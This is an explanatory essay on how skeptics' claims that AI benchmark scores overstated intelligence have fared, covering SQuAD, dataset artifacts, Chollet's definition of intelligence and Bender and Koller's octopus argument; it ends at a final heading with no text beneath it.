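# Skeptics' claims that benchmark gains overstated AI intelligence, and how they fared

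## The claims, and how they can be scored

AI researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Scores on many benchmarks rose fast during the 2010s, and on a few they passed the score of a sample of people. From about 2018, some researchers argued that these gains overstated what the systems could do. Some of them had found flaws in the tests. Others thought that no benchmark score could show intelligence or understanding, or expected the systems to disappoint once companies put them to work. Many of these arguments are now old enough to check.

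### A reading test in January 2018

The dispute reached the newspapers in January 2018, when Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. The model scored 82.44 and humans scored 82.304. A Microsoft model scored 82.650, but by Alibaba's account that result became final a day later. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, spoke of "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in the company's own report, Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. A Bloomberg story in Fortune made an even stronger claim in its headline, *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

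Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the SQuAD test by paying online workers to write questions about single paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 questions. Every answer is a span, meaning a run of words copied from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", so the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A system gets the paragraph and the question, and has to pick where the answer starts and stops.

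SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match one of the reference answers word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "monsoon trough" and a system answers "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match score is zero. F1 also ignores "the", so two of the system's four remaining words are in the reference (precision 0.5), and both reference words are in the answer (recall 1). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.67 here. The final F1 score is the average over all questions.

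The monsoon example comes from the human answers. To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two extra answers to each test question, treated the second answer as the human's, and graded it against the others. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, and lost points mostly over phrases like that one. For the revised version 1.1, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.304 on exact match and 91.221 on F1. Alibaba claimed its win on exact match, which penalizes a slightly longer phrase more than F1 does. The human score also depends on the method used to measure it. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing dataset, put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7, while the test's makers put it at 90.5. The best published model of the time scored 77.8, about 3 points behind people by the first figure and 13 by the second.

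Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) judged the headlines wrong. It pointed out that the exact answer is always in the paragraph, so a system can answer with a single cut and paste. The workers who supplied the human answers had about 24 seconds a question and earned a few cents for each. When asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one answered "Edinburgh" and two others named the building, which lowered the human score though nobody had misread anything. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar Ilan University, explained that the human answers were there "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, argued in posts that appear in The Next Web's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs* (2018) that SQuAD shows machines can highlight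 relevant passages, "not that they understand those passages".

These are good objections to the words "reading" and "better than humans", but they don't apply to the speed of the improvement. The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues built in 2016 had an exact match score of 40.4 on the test questions, and within two years the leading systems had doubled it.

### How a leaderboard came to stand for progress

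The Alibaba model was tested on roughly ten thousand questions, although Bloomberg reported that it answered more than 100,000. Rajpurkar and colleagues had put 80% of the articles into a training set, from which a model learns, and held back 10% as a test set for the final scoring. Builders could use the remaining 10% to check their work along the way. On a test set of that size, Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points comes to about fourteen answers.

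Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarizes the method in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." The public ranking is called the leaderboard. It usually includes a human baseline as the score to beat, which is how well a sample of people did on the same questions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. After two decades of similar promises, DARPA, the US military's research agency and a main funder of the field, could not tell whether anything was improving. In the late 1980s it began setting benchmarks, which were common tasks with public training data and unseen test data. Koch and Peterson (2024), who interviewed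 researchers and funders for *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that the field stopped judging work on theory, simplicity and explanation in exchange for one clear measure, accuracy, which outsiders could also understand.

ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs with a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, gave that signal its authority. Entrants sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010. AlexNet won in 2012 with 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up. It was the only entry that year to use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly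 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained person. It fell to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organizers retired the classification contest.

Most vision researchers had dismissed neural networks before 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma against them and says "it took striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood" to start changing minds. Those results began to persuade researchers when years of argument had not, which helps explain why people then trusted leaderboards to answer larger questions.

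The conclusions one can draw from a score depend on what one is willing to assume. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements of a set of models, together with assumptions, justify an inference. Headline writers made three inferences at once from the 82.44 score, each of which needs its own assumptions. The first is that the model would do about as well on fresh questions gathered in the same way, which requires that the test questions be a large enough random sample and that they played no part in building the model. The second is that it would do well on other reading tests, which requires that its performance hold steady when the texts and the question style change. The third is that it can read, which requires that picking out spans capture what matters about reading.

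### Five claims

Critics have attacked that chain of inference in different places, and people often run their claims together.

The best-documented claim is that datasets contain artifacts, accidental patterns that give away answers, and that models exploit them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It got 67% right on one popular dataset, where always choosing the most common answer gets 34.3%. The workers who wrote the sentences had habits, such as using "nobody" or "never" for a contradiction. A model that picks up on such habits has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the test but fails when conditions change.

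Benjamin Recht claims that a test without such giveaways can also overstate models' ability, because their scores fall on new data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 11% to 14% on the new photographs, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

AI researcher François Chollet's objection would apply even to a flawless test whose scores held up. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it had. Skill at tasks is "merely the output" of that process, and a system can gain it with enough training data.

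The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text cannot produce understanding. They said that a model trained to predict words sees only the form of language, and that form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". This claim also doesn't depend on the quality of any test.

The last claim is that high scores will not carry over to real work. Marcus, for example, suggested in a 2025 op-ed, quoted at length in the newsletter Understanding AI, that persistent errors and made-up facts may be one reason generative AI had not brought the profits and productivity the industry predicted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) states more generally that models often excel on benchmarks but underperform in practice, especially once a benchmark nears saturation, when top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between systems.

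A person can accept any of these claims without accepting the others. For example, Recht and colleagues reported that each point of accuracy gained on the old photographs came with a larger gain on the new ones, which would be surprising if researchers had only been tuning their models to the old test.

### The case for the scores

The skeptics' opponents accept that benchmarks have artifacts and that researchers tune their systems to them. But they argue that these flaws are small compared with the growth in ability, and that many of them shrink as models get larger and train on more data. So they think a critic who points to an older model's failures is describing problems that no longer exist.

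Samuel Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warns that his field had begun to describe its systems as weaker than they were. He is hard for the skeptics to dismiss, because he helped create the dataset in which Gururangan and colleagues found their 67% and co-authored the paper that reported it. Around the same time he was designing GLUE, a test meant to measure real language understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* For his 2021 paper, Bowman sampled ten papers from a conference that year that analyzed language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could easily have used instead, reached 96%.

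Bowman also objects to test sets that people build by keeping only the questions a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero by construction, and similar models will do badly, whatever their ability. His practical worry is credibility. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to listen to researchers who say it understands nothing, even when they go on to warn, correctly, that it is biased. (Bias is one flaw that he does not expect scale to remove.)

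Hardt lists the standard complaints about benchmarks and says they are all true, but points out that competing on benchmarks still drove the progress of the 2010s. His explanation is that a model that beats another on ImageNet tends to beat it on other image collections, even though the accuracy figures change a great deal. That supports using leaderboards to tell which model is better, but not to compare models with people, because that comparison depends on the absolute score.

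### What later systems can and cannot overturn

Part of this disagreement disappears once one asks what each claim is about, as three examples from January 2018 show. Full Fact observed that every SQuAD answer sits in the paragraph. This is a claim about the test, and it would remain true even if a system scored 100. A report in Valley News said that adding gibberish to a passage tended to confuse the systems. This is a claim about the models of the time, so it may not hold for later ones. By Bowman's reckoning, systems from 2019 had already halved the error rate on passages with misleading sentences added. O'Brien (2018), in *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*, made a forecast, telling readers of the Associated Press not to expect a literary analysis of *War and Peace* from an AI "any time soon". Chatbots now write such essays on request, so the forecast no longer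 holds, though O'Brien set no date and one could still dispute what "soon" meant.

A single paper often contains all three kinds of claim, and each should be scored separately. The 67% that Gururangan and colleagues reported is a fact about a dataset. Their finding that leading models relied heavily on the artifacts is about the models of 2018. They also wrote that "supervised models will exploit shortcuts in the data" wherever shortcuts exist, a claim that also covers future models.

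Chollet's claim and that of Bender and Koller are harder to score, because no result can refute a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with definitions of general intelligence: some are so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's may be so narrow that its test measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Bowman notes that no prediction follows from Bender and Koller's argument alone about how a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in text. One can still score any predictions that Chollet, Bender and Koller, or people citing them, drew from these claims.

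Four verdicts cover the outcomes:

- Borne out: what the critic predicted happened and still holds. A flaw in a test belongs here too if it is still there when people look again.
- Overtaken: the claim was true of the systems of its time and is no longer true of later ones.
- Failed: the critic predicted something that did not happen.
- Open: the date has not come, or the available evidence cannot decide the claim.

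Separating overtaken claims from failed ones is fairer to the critics. If someone accurately reported a weakness in 2018 that no current model has, the claim was right and has since been overtaken, whereas a prediction that the weakness would persist has failed. One open claim comes from Marcus's op-ed, which cites a financial analysis projecting an $800 billion shortfall in AI companies' revenue by the end of 2030.

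## Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects that benchmarks measure skill, which a machine can have without being good at learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he points out that skill at chess shows an ability to learn in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn something else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but neither the machine nor what researchers learned by building it was much use beyond similar board games.

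Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or with training data. To show what data can do, he imagines a lookup table that pairs situations with good responses. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar one it has stored and repeats that response. This is hardly intelligent, but with unlimited examples the table could master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough.

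Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### Levels of generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and Chollet ranks systems by how large that difference can be. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game ranks lowest. It doesn't generalize at all, because no situation is new to it. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many labeled ones. Broad generalization extends to a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee.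 A robot that could make coffee in a random kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly some other species.

Chollet placed the deep learning systems of the time at the level of local generalization. He accepted that later methods derived from deep learning might generalize more strongly, but wrote that high skill alone could never show that they did.

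It also matters whether a system's developers have seen a task before. Suppose an engineer studies the questions on an IQ test and writes a program to solve them. The program has never seen the questions, but its success reflects the engineer's thinking. Chollet therefore wants tests made of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and calls success on them developer-aware generalization. Combining several tasks into one benchmark, as in GLUE, does not achieve this, because developers know the tasks in advance and can train for them.

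### The formula

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system learns, and counts only skills that are valuable and involve some uncertainty. With slightly simpler notation than his, it is:

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- The scope is the set of tasks on which one judges the system. It contains only tasks that the system is able to learn and that the evaluator values.
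- ω is the value the evaluator puts on a task.
- θ is the skill threshold, the score at which the evaluator considers the task solved.
- C is a curriculum, meaning the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through as it learns. The sum Σ covers every curriculum that gets the system to the threshold, each weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that succeeds only half the time loses credit.
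- GD is generalization difficulty, or how far a solution that works in the test must differ from the simplest one that worked in training.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge in the system before it starts learning the task.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information it gets while learning.

Chollet measures the last three in lengths of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose that the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and that someone who already had the untrained system would need to write only another 800 bits to get it. The system's priors are then 200/1,000, or 0.2. If having the simplest perfect training solution as well cuts the remaining work to 300 bits, the generalization difficulty is 0.3. (Chollet's wording describes this as the fraction that the training solution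 explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained.)

One of his examples shows why the simplest rule that fits the training data may not be enough. A system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

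The amount of experience depends on the learner as well as the lessons. If a fast learner picks up everything it needs in the first ten of 100 steps, the 90 repetitions that follow don't count as experience, but all 100 steps count for a slow learner that needs them.

### Ten units against a thousand

Take two systems that reach a skill of 0.8 on the same tasks, system A after 10 units of experience and system B after 1,000. A benchmark would declare a tie. Let every task have a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and suppose that neither system has any relevant priors. The simplified score is skill × difficulty / (priors + experience):

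A: 0.8 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.04

B: 0.8 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0004

A scores 100 times higher. But if A's developers had built in 990 units of relevant knowledge, A's denominator would also be 1,000, and its lead would disappear.

This calculation simplifies the full formula. It gives each system a single curriculum that always succeeds, and treats all tasks as equally hard and equally valuable. It counts experience in arbitrary units, while the full formula uses fractions of a program's length and excludes information irrelevant to the task. It also gives both systems the same generalization difficulty, which in the full formula depends on a system's initial knowledge. With 990 units of built-in knowledge, A would probably have a lower generalization difficulty, and its score would fall below B's.

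### Nobody can compute the real thing

The full formula cannot be computed in general because it relies on algorithmic complexity. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue between a logician and a former student, Gurevich (2024) explains that no program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, or even get within a fixed margin of it. The formula's results also depend on the choice of programming language. Switching languages can add a constant to every program's length. Theorists usually ignore such constants, but generalization difficulty is a ratio, and adding a constant to both halves changes it. In Gurevich's example, a task's difficulty rises from 1/100 to 1,000,001/1,000,100, almost the maximum of 1, in a language where every length is a million units greater.

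This damages comparisons between tasks more than comparisons between systems. If A and B face one task that is equally difficult for both, Gurevich's extra million rescales both scores by the same factor, so A's score is still 100 times B's. But it can change which tasks dominate an average over many tasks.

Gurevich also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with this mathematics, and concludes that Chollet's approach does not really depend on it. That seems right, since Chollet himself says that fully quantifying priors would be impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He also admits that ARC, the set of puzzles he published with the definition, has no measure of generalization difficulty. The useful part of his approach is the advice to ask how much help a system had before giving it credit for a score.

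### Where learning starts

That advice is hard to apply to language models because it isn't clear where their learning starts. Developers pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text before anyone gives it a particular task. One can count that text as experience, or treat the pretrained model as the starting point and count what it knows as priors.

Priors and experience both go into the denominator, but experience adds up at every step, so all the repetition a slow learner needs lowers its score. Priors include only the relevant knowledge that ended up in the system, and their value can't exceed 1. Counting pretraining as a prior therefore hides how slowly the model learned. But it also lowers the generalization difficulty of any task that the pretraining already covered, which lowers the score.

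The same dispute comes up when people compare models with humans. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, calls such comparisons unfair because evolution and childhood have prepared people too. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent almost two decades learning how the world works. The post describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognize them. People then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under two.

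Steven Byrnes, whose views the post discusses, replied in the comments that people would still win a fair comparison. He argued that if a known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would have built a self-driving car that way. He also pointed out that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, even though vision supplies nearly all the data that reaches the brain. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it is almost 600 times the teenager's 30 hours.

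Chollet's own rule is stricter. He wants a test of human-like intelligence to rely only on knowledge people are born with, which he takes to be basic ideas about objects, agents, numbers and space. He says developers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors. If pretraining counts as a prior, this rule, taken literally, would exclude any model trained on internet text.

### Why efficiency?

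Other critics ask why learning quickly should matter more than being able to do things. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model whose parameters are frozen and which can no longer learn. If the model keeps solving problems of a certain kind, the paper's definition counts it as intelligent in that domain and treats efficiency as a separate dimension. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, likewise says that a trained system that has stopped learning has zero current efficiency but not zero intelligence. Chollet would call the frozen model a product of intelligence, and he compares such programs to the ink and paper of a written proof.

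In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They judge a system by how many domains it can handle and how well. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they regard efficiency as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of its definition. They made this point mainly against commercial demands on AI, including instant learning, but it also applies to Chollet's definition.

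Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn faster than adults, so on this definition people would get less intelligent as they grow up. He adds that learning curves can cross. One student may reach 90% quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes faster. Chollet's formula handles this by fixing a skill threshold, but then the ranking of the two students depends on a threshold that Chollet himself calls subjective.

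Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish definitions of intelligence based on learning from those based on what a system can do. Like Chollet, they prefer the first kind, for the practical reason that one can measure how fast a system adapts, whereas measuring everything it can do would take an endless list of benchmarks. But they think Chollet is inconsistent to speak of general intelligence while admitting that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

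Defining intelligence by learning rather than performance can change whether an AI system counts as intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the argument that AI systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the argument could succeed under a definition based on performance, but it failed under Chollet's. Its defenders can reply that a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also have to solve contrived puzzles. The paper treats this as a reasonable argument about which definition should have authority, and more test results won't settle that.

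When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Gurevich finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Chollet concedes this point. He offers the definition as a guide for research and says that many others may be valid. This makes his position easier to defend but limits what it can show about benchmarks, because a high score may greatly overstate how well a system learns and still accurately reflect what it can do.

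### What should happen to benchmark scores

Some consequences of the definition can be tested. If developers raised a system's score only by adding knowledge or data for that kind of task, the system should do much worse on tasks new to both it and them, and it should need as much practice as before to learn each one. A system that has become better at learning should need less practice. Chollet suggests training a system on one game, then measuring how much practice it needs to reach a set level in related games its developers have never seen. He notes that a strong human Dota 2 player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

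Either explanation could account for a rising score on a familiar test, and the formula does not determine which is right in a given case. It also does not predict when scores will stop rising or at what level. Chollet's lookup table improves at any task for which it has more data, so scores could keep rising for as long as developers can find or make the data, and the resulting systems could be very useful for work that resembles that data. The formula leaves open whether training on enough different tasks would eventually make a system better at learning new ones.

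## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that text alone cannot teach a system meaning, and that more text would not help. Their argument concerns what the training contained, whereas Chollet's question concerns how much training a system needed to reach its score. They were responding to researchers and journalists who described BERT and similar models as understanding language. Their argument covers all language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings of characters, words or sentences.

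### The steps of the argument

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent it can evoke. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Understanding means getting from e to i, and listeners have to work out much of this themselves. Someone asked by a photographer to "do a Napoleon" has to infer that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

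With these definitions, the argument runs:

1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intents, which are about things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

The first two steps don't establish the conclusion without the third, because people often work out things they have never observed. Bender and Koller support the third step partly with research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when the speaker was in the room but not when the speaker was recorded. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a program that reads more text than any person could.

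### The octopus and the bear

Their best-known support for the third step is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first and can never see the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

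The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A is satisfied. When a bear attacks, A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. A would now discover the deception if she survived long enough.

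The bear scene mixes the ability to recognize objects with the ability to write a helpful message about them. The octopus could not pick a stick out of a pile of objects, but A can do that herself. To write her a helpful message, the octopus only has to know how words like "stick", "sharpen" and "bear" fit together. Bender and Koller add that the task takes reasoning and creative thinking, so a failure would not show that a lack of meaning was the cause.

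### How later models do on the concrete tests

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. One of its five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over one's head. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

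Those last words are a prediction about every future system trained only on text. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that it was wrong, citing 2023 work that taught small language models to add. The arithmetic prediction had already failed within months, when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was trained only on text and could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples.

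Bender and Koller expected any pure language model to fail at sums, even though GPT-2 had trained on web text that included them. This weakens the reply that written sums are more than form because each pairs a problem with its answer, although Bender and Koller make a similar concession about computer code.

The bear test gives a less clear result. The account of GPT-2's answers was accurate but does not describe current chatbots, which give sensible advice about bears. However, people have written a great deal about surviving bear attacks, and today's chatbots have trained on more than text.

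Two other tests are stricter. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does when it runs, and must then give a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large set of unconnected photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that the tests are unfair, and say that this is the point, since the training lacks what the task requires. Current systems can do both tasks, but they have seen programs with their outputs and photographs with their captions, so their success doesn't contradict the prediction that a model trained without these pairings would fail. That prediction remains open.

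### What the argument implies for benchmarks

Bender and Koller explicitly exempt systems trained on reading tests such as SQuAD from their argument. The data for these tests marks how pieces of text relate to each other, for example which phrase answers which question, so they accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from it. Their argument therefore does not show that the 2018 headlines about SQuAD were wrong. Their rule of thumb for such scores is that a test probably contains artifacts if a system beats the level at which human annotators agree with each other.

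In the better-known and less cautious sequel, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues looked at BERT's record scores on GLUE, SQuAD and a commonsense test and declared that "no actual language understanding is taking place". They based this on the argument from form and on experiments in which the models' advantage disappeared once researchers removed accidental cues from some tests. They asked whether a model that can "cheat its way through tests" helps anyone learn how to build a machine that understands. They also worried about wasted effort, since about 26% of the papers they sampled from three major conferences cited the BERT paper.

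The experimental reason applies to the models the researchers tested, but not to a later model that keeps its score without the cues. The argument from form would still apply to that model if it had trained only on text. The paper's famous phrase comes from this second argument. The paper says that a language model stitches together forms it has seen according to how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

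### Can a correct answer count as evidence?

In 2018, researchers built translation systems by training on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they would then infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could make the same inference about any task that a text-only system masters.

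They do not rely on it consistently. They also predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and that the octopus's language would eventually diverge from that of someone who can connect words to the world. These predictions are about behavior, but they have no date and no particular test, so they remain unresolved. If a system passes one test, a critic can always ask for a more sensitive one. The arithmetic claim was more useful because it specified a task, as did some forecasts by Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Douglas Hofstadter.

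Bowman complains that papers cite Bender and Koller as if they had measured how particular models perform. One paper used their conclusion to justify a new training technique, but the resulting model would still learn from form alone and so, by their argument, could not learn meaning either.

No test score could settle the definition in the argument's first step, just as none could settle Chollet's definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that, on this account, systems that handle only form fail to understand by definition, and that the octopus test has severe drawbacks like those of Turing's original test. Whether text alone can teach meaning also depends on the theory of meaning. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The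 morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that if meaning is purely reference, text-only models lack it unless they acquire reference indirectly, but that they arguably capture something like sense.

### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first step, saying that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning without showing it. "Justice" is meaningful but has no object to point to, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to its referents. A stamp could be clear glass, or a pheromone used by intelligent ants, and people would still recognize it as a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter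 delivered.

In philosophy, conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has part of the meaning of "stamp". It lacks other parts, such as what a stamp looks like, but people's concepts have gaps too. People talked meaningfully about water long before anyone knew it was H₂O.

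The examples of justice and tiny accordions only partly count against Bender and Koller, who define meaning through communicative intents, not objects. Their definition can cover both examples because it allows intents about bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind. The main disagreement is over whether relations among concepts are enough for meaning, or whether some concepts must also connect to something outside the system. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They also think we can learn which meanings a model has by studying its internal states, but not from knowing its training data.

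### Looking inside the networks

The third step is that text does not carry enough information. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to an astronomer, who cannot touch the stars but can look for the simplest theory that explains their movements. Piantadosi and Hill similarly argue that one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon because gravity produced the moon's motion, just as human concepts produced the text that models train on.

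Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of such a system in a 2018 lecture that "it's actually got lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*). Bender and Koller could accept this, since they agree that models learn a great deal about grammar and about which words are similar. But they would have to reject Hinton's claim, in a 2023 television interview, that a system has to understand sentences to predict the next word well.

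Researchers can partly test this by looking for a model of the world inside a network. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to choose legal moves almost every time. The researchers then used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to identify what was on each square, and recovered most of the board. When they changed the internal activity to flip a disc, the network's moves changed to fit the new position. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network used a simpler code, which recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

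Piantadosi and Hill cite related findings for ordinary language. One text-only model had learned much about which colors are close to which, and others kept track of objects and situations as a text went on. The parrots paper's claim that text from a language model is not, and could not be, grounded in "any model of the world" has failed as a general rule.

The internal models can be poor, though. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from them contained streets that don't exist, and the networks did badly when forced to take detours. Even a good internal model of an Othello board does not connect the word "disc" to a piece of plastic, so these experiments do not undermine Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

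In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave. They described invented languages to five model setups, with rules that go against common patterns in real text, and gave no examples of the output they wanted. A system that only copied familiar word patterns should have drifted toward wrong answers. The models' answers moved in the direction the rules required, and some matched a complex translation key exactly, though performance varied a lot between models. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models used the content of the instructions, but say this is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. They tested a popular reading of the parrot phrase, that models only reuse surface patterns, which is easier to test than the claim about communicative intent.

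### Training on more than text

The second step applies to few of today's leading systems, because developers train them on images as well as text and adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, which act, observe the effects and adapt to them. An agent that runs a Java program and reads the result gets exactly the information that the Java test left out.

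Bender and Koller wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning from photographs or signs of successful communication, to the extent that this data reflects what people intended. When Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers in 2022, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and about two thirds agreed once the training could include images and other data. So even if Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is sound, it does not show that current systems have failed to learn meaning. That would require a separate argument that images, ratings and feedback provide too little of the missing connection between words and what people intend by them.

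### Bender's position in 2026

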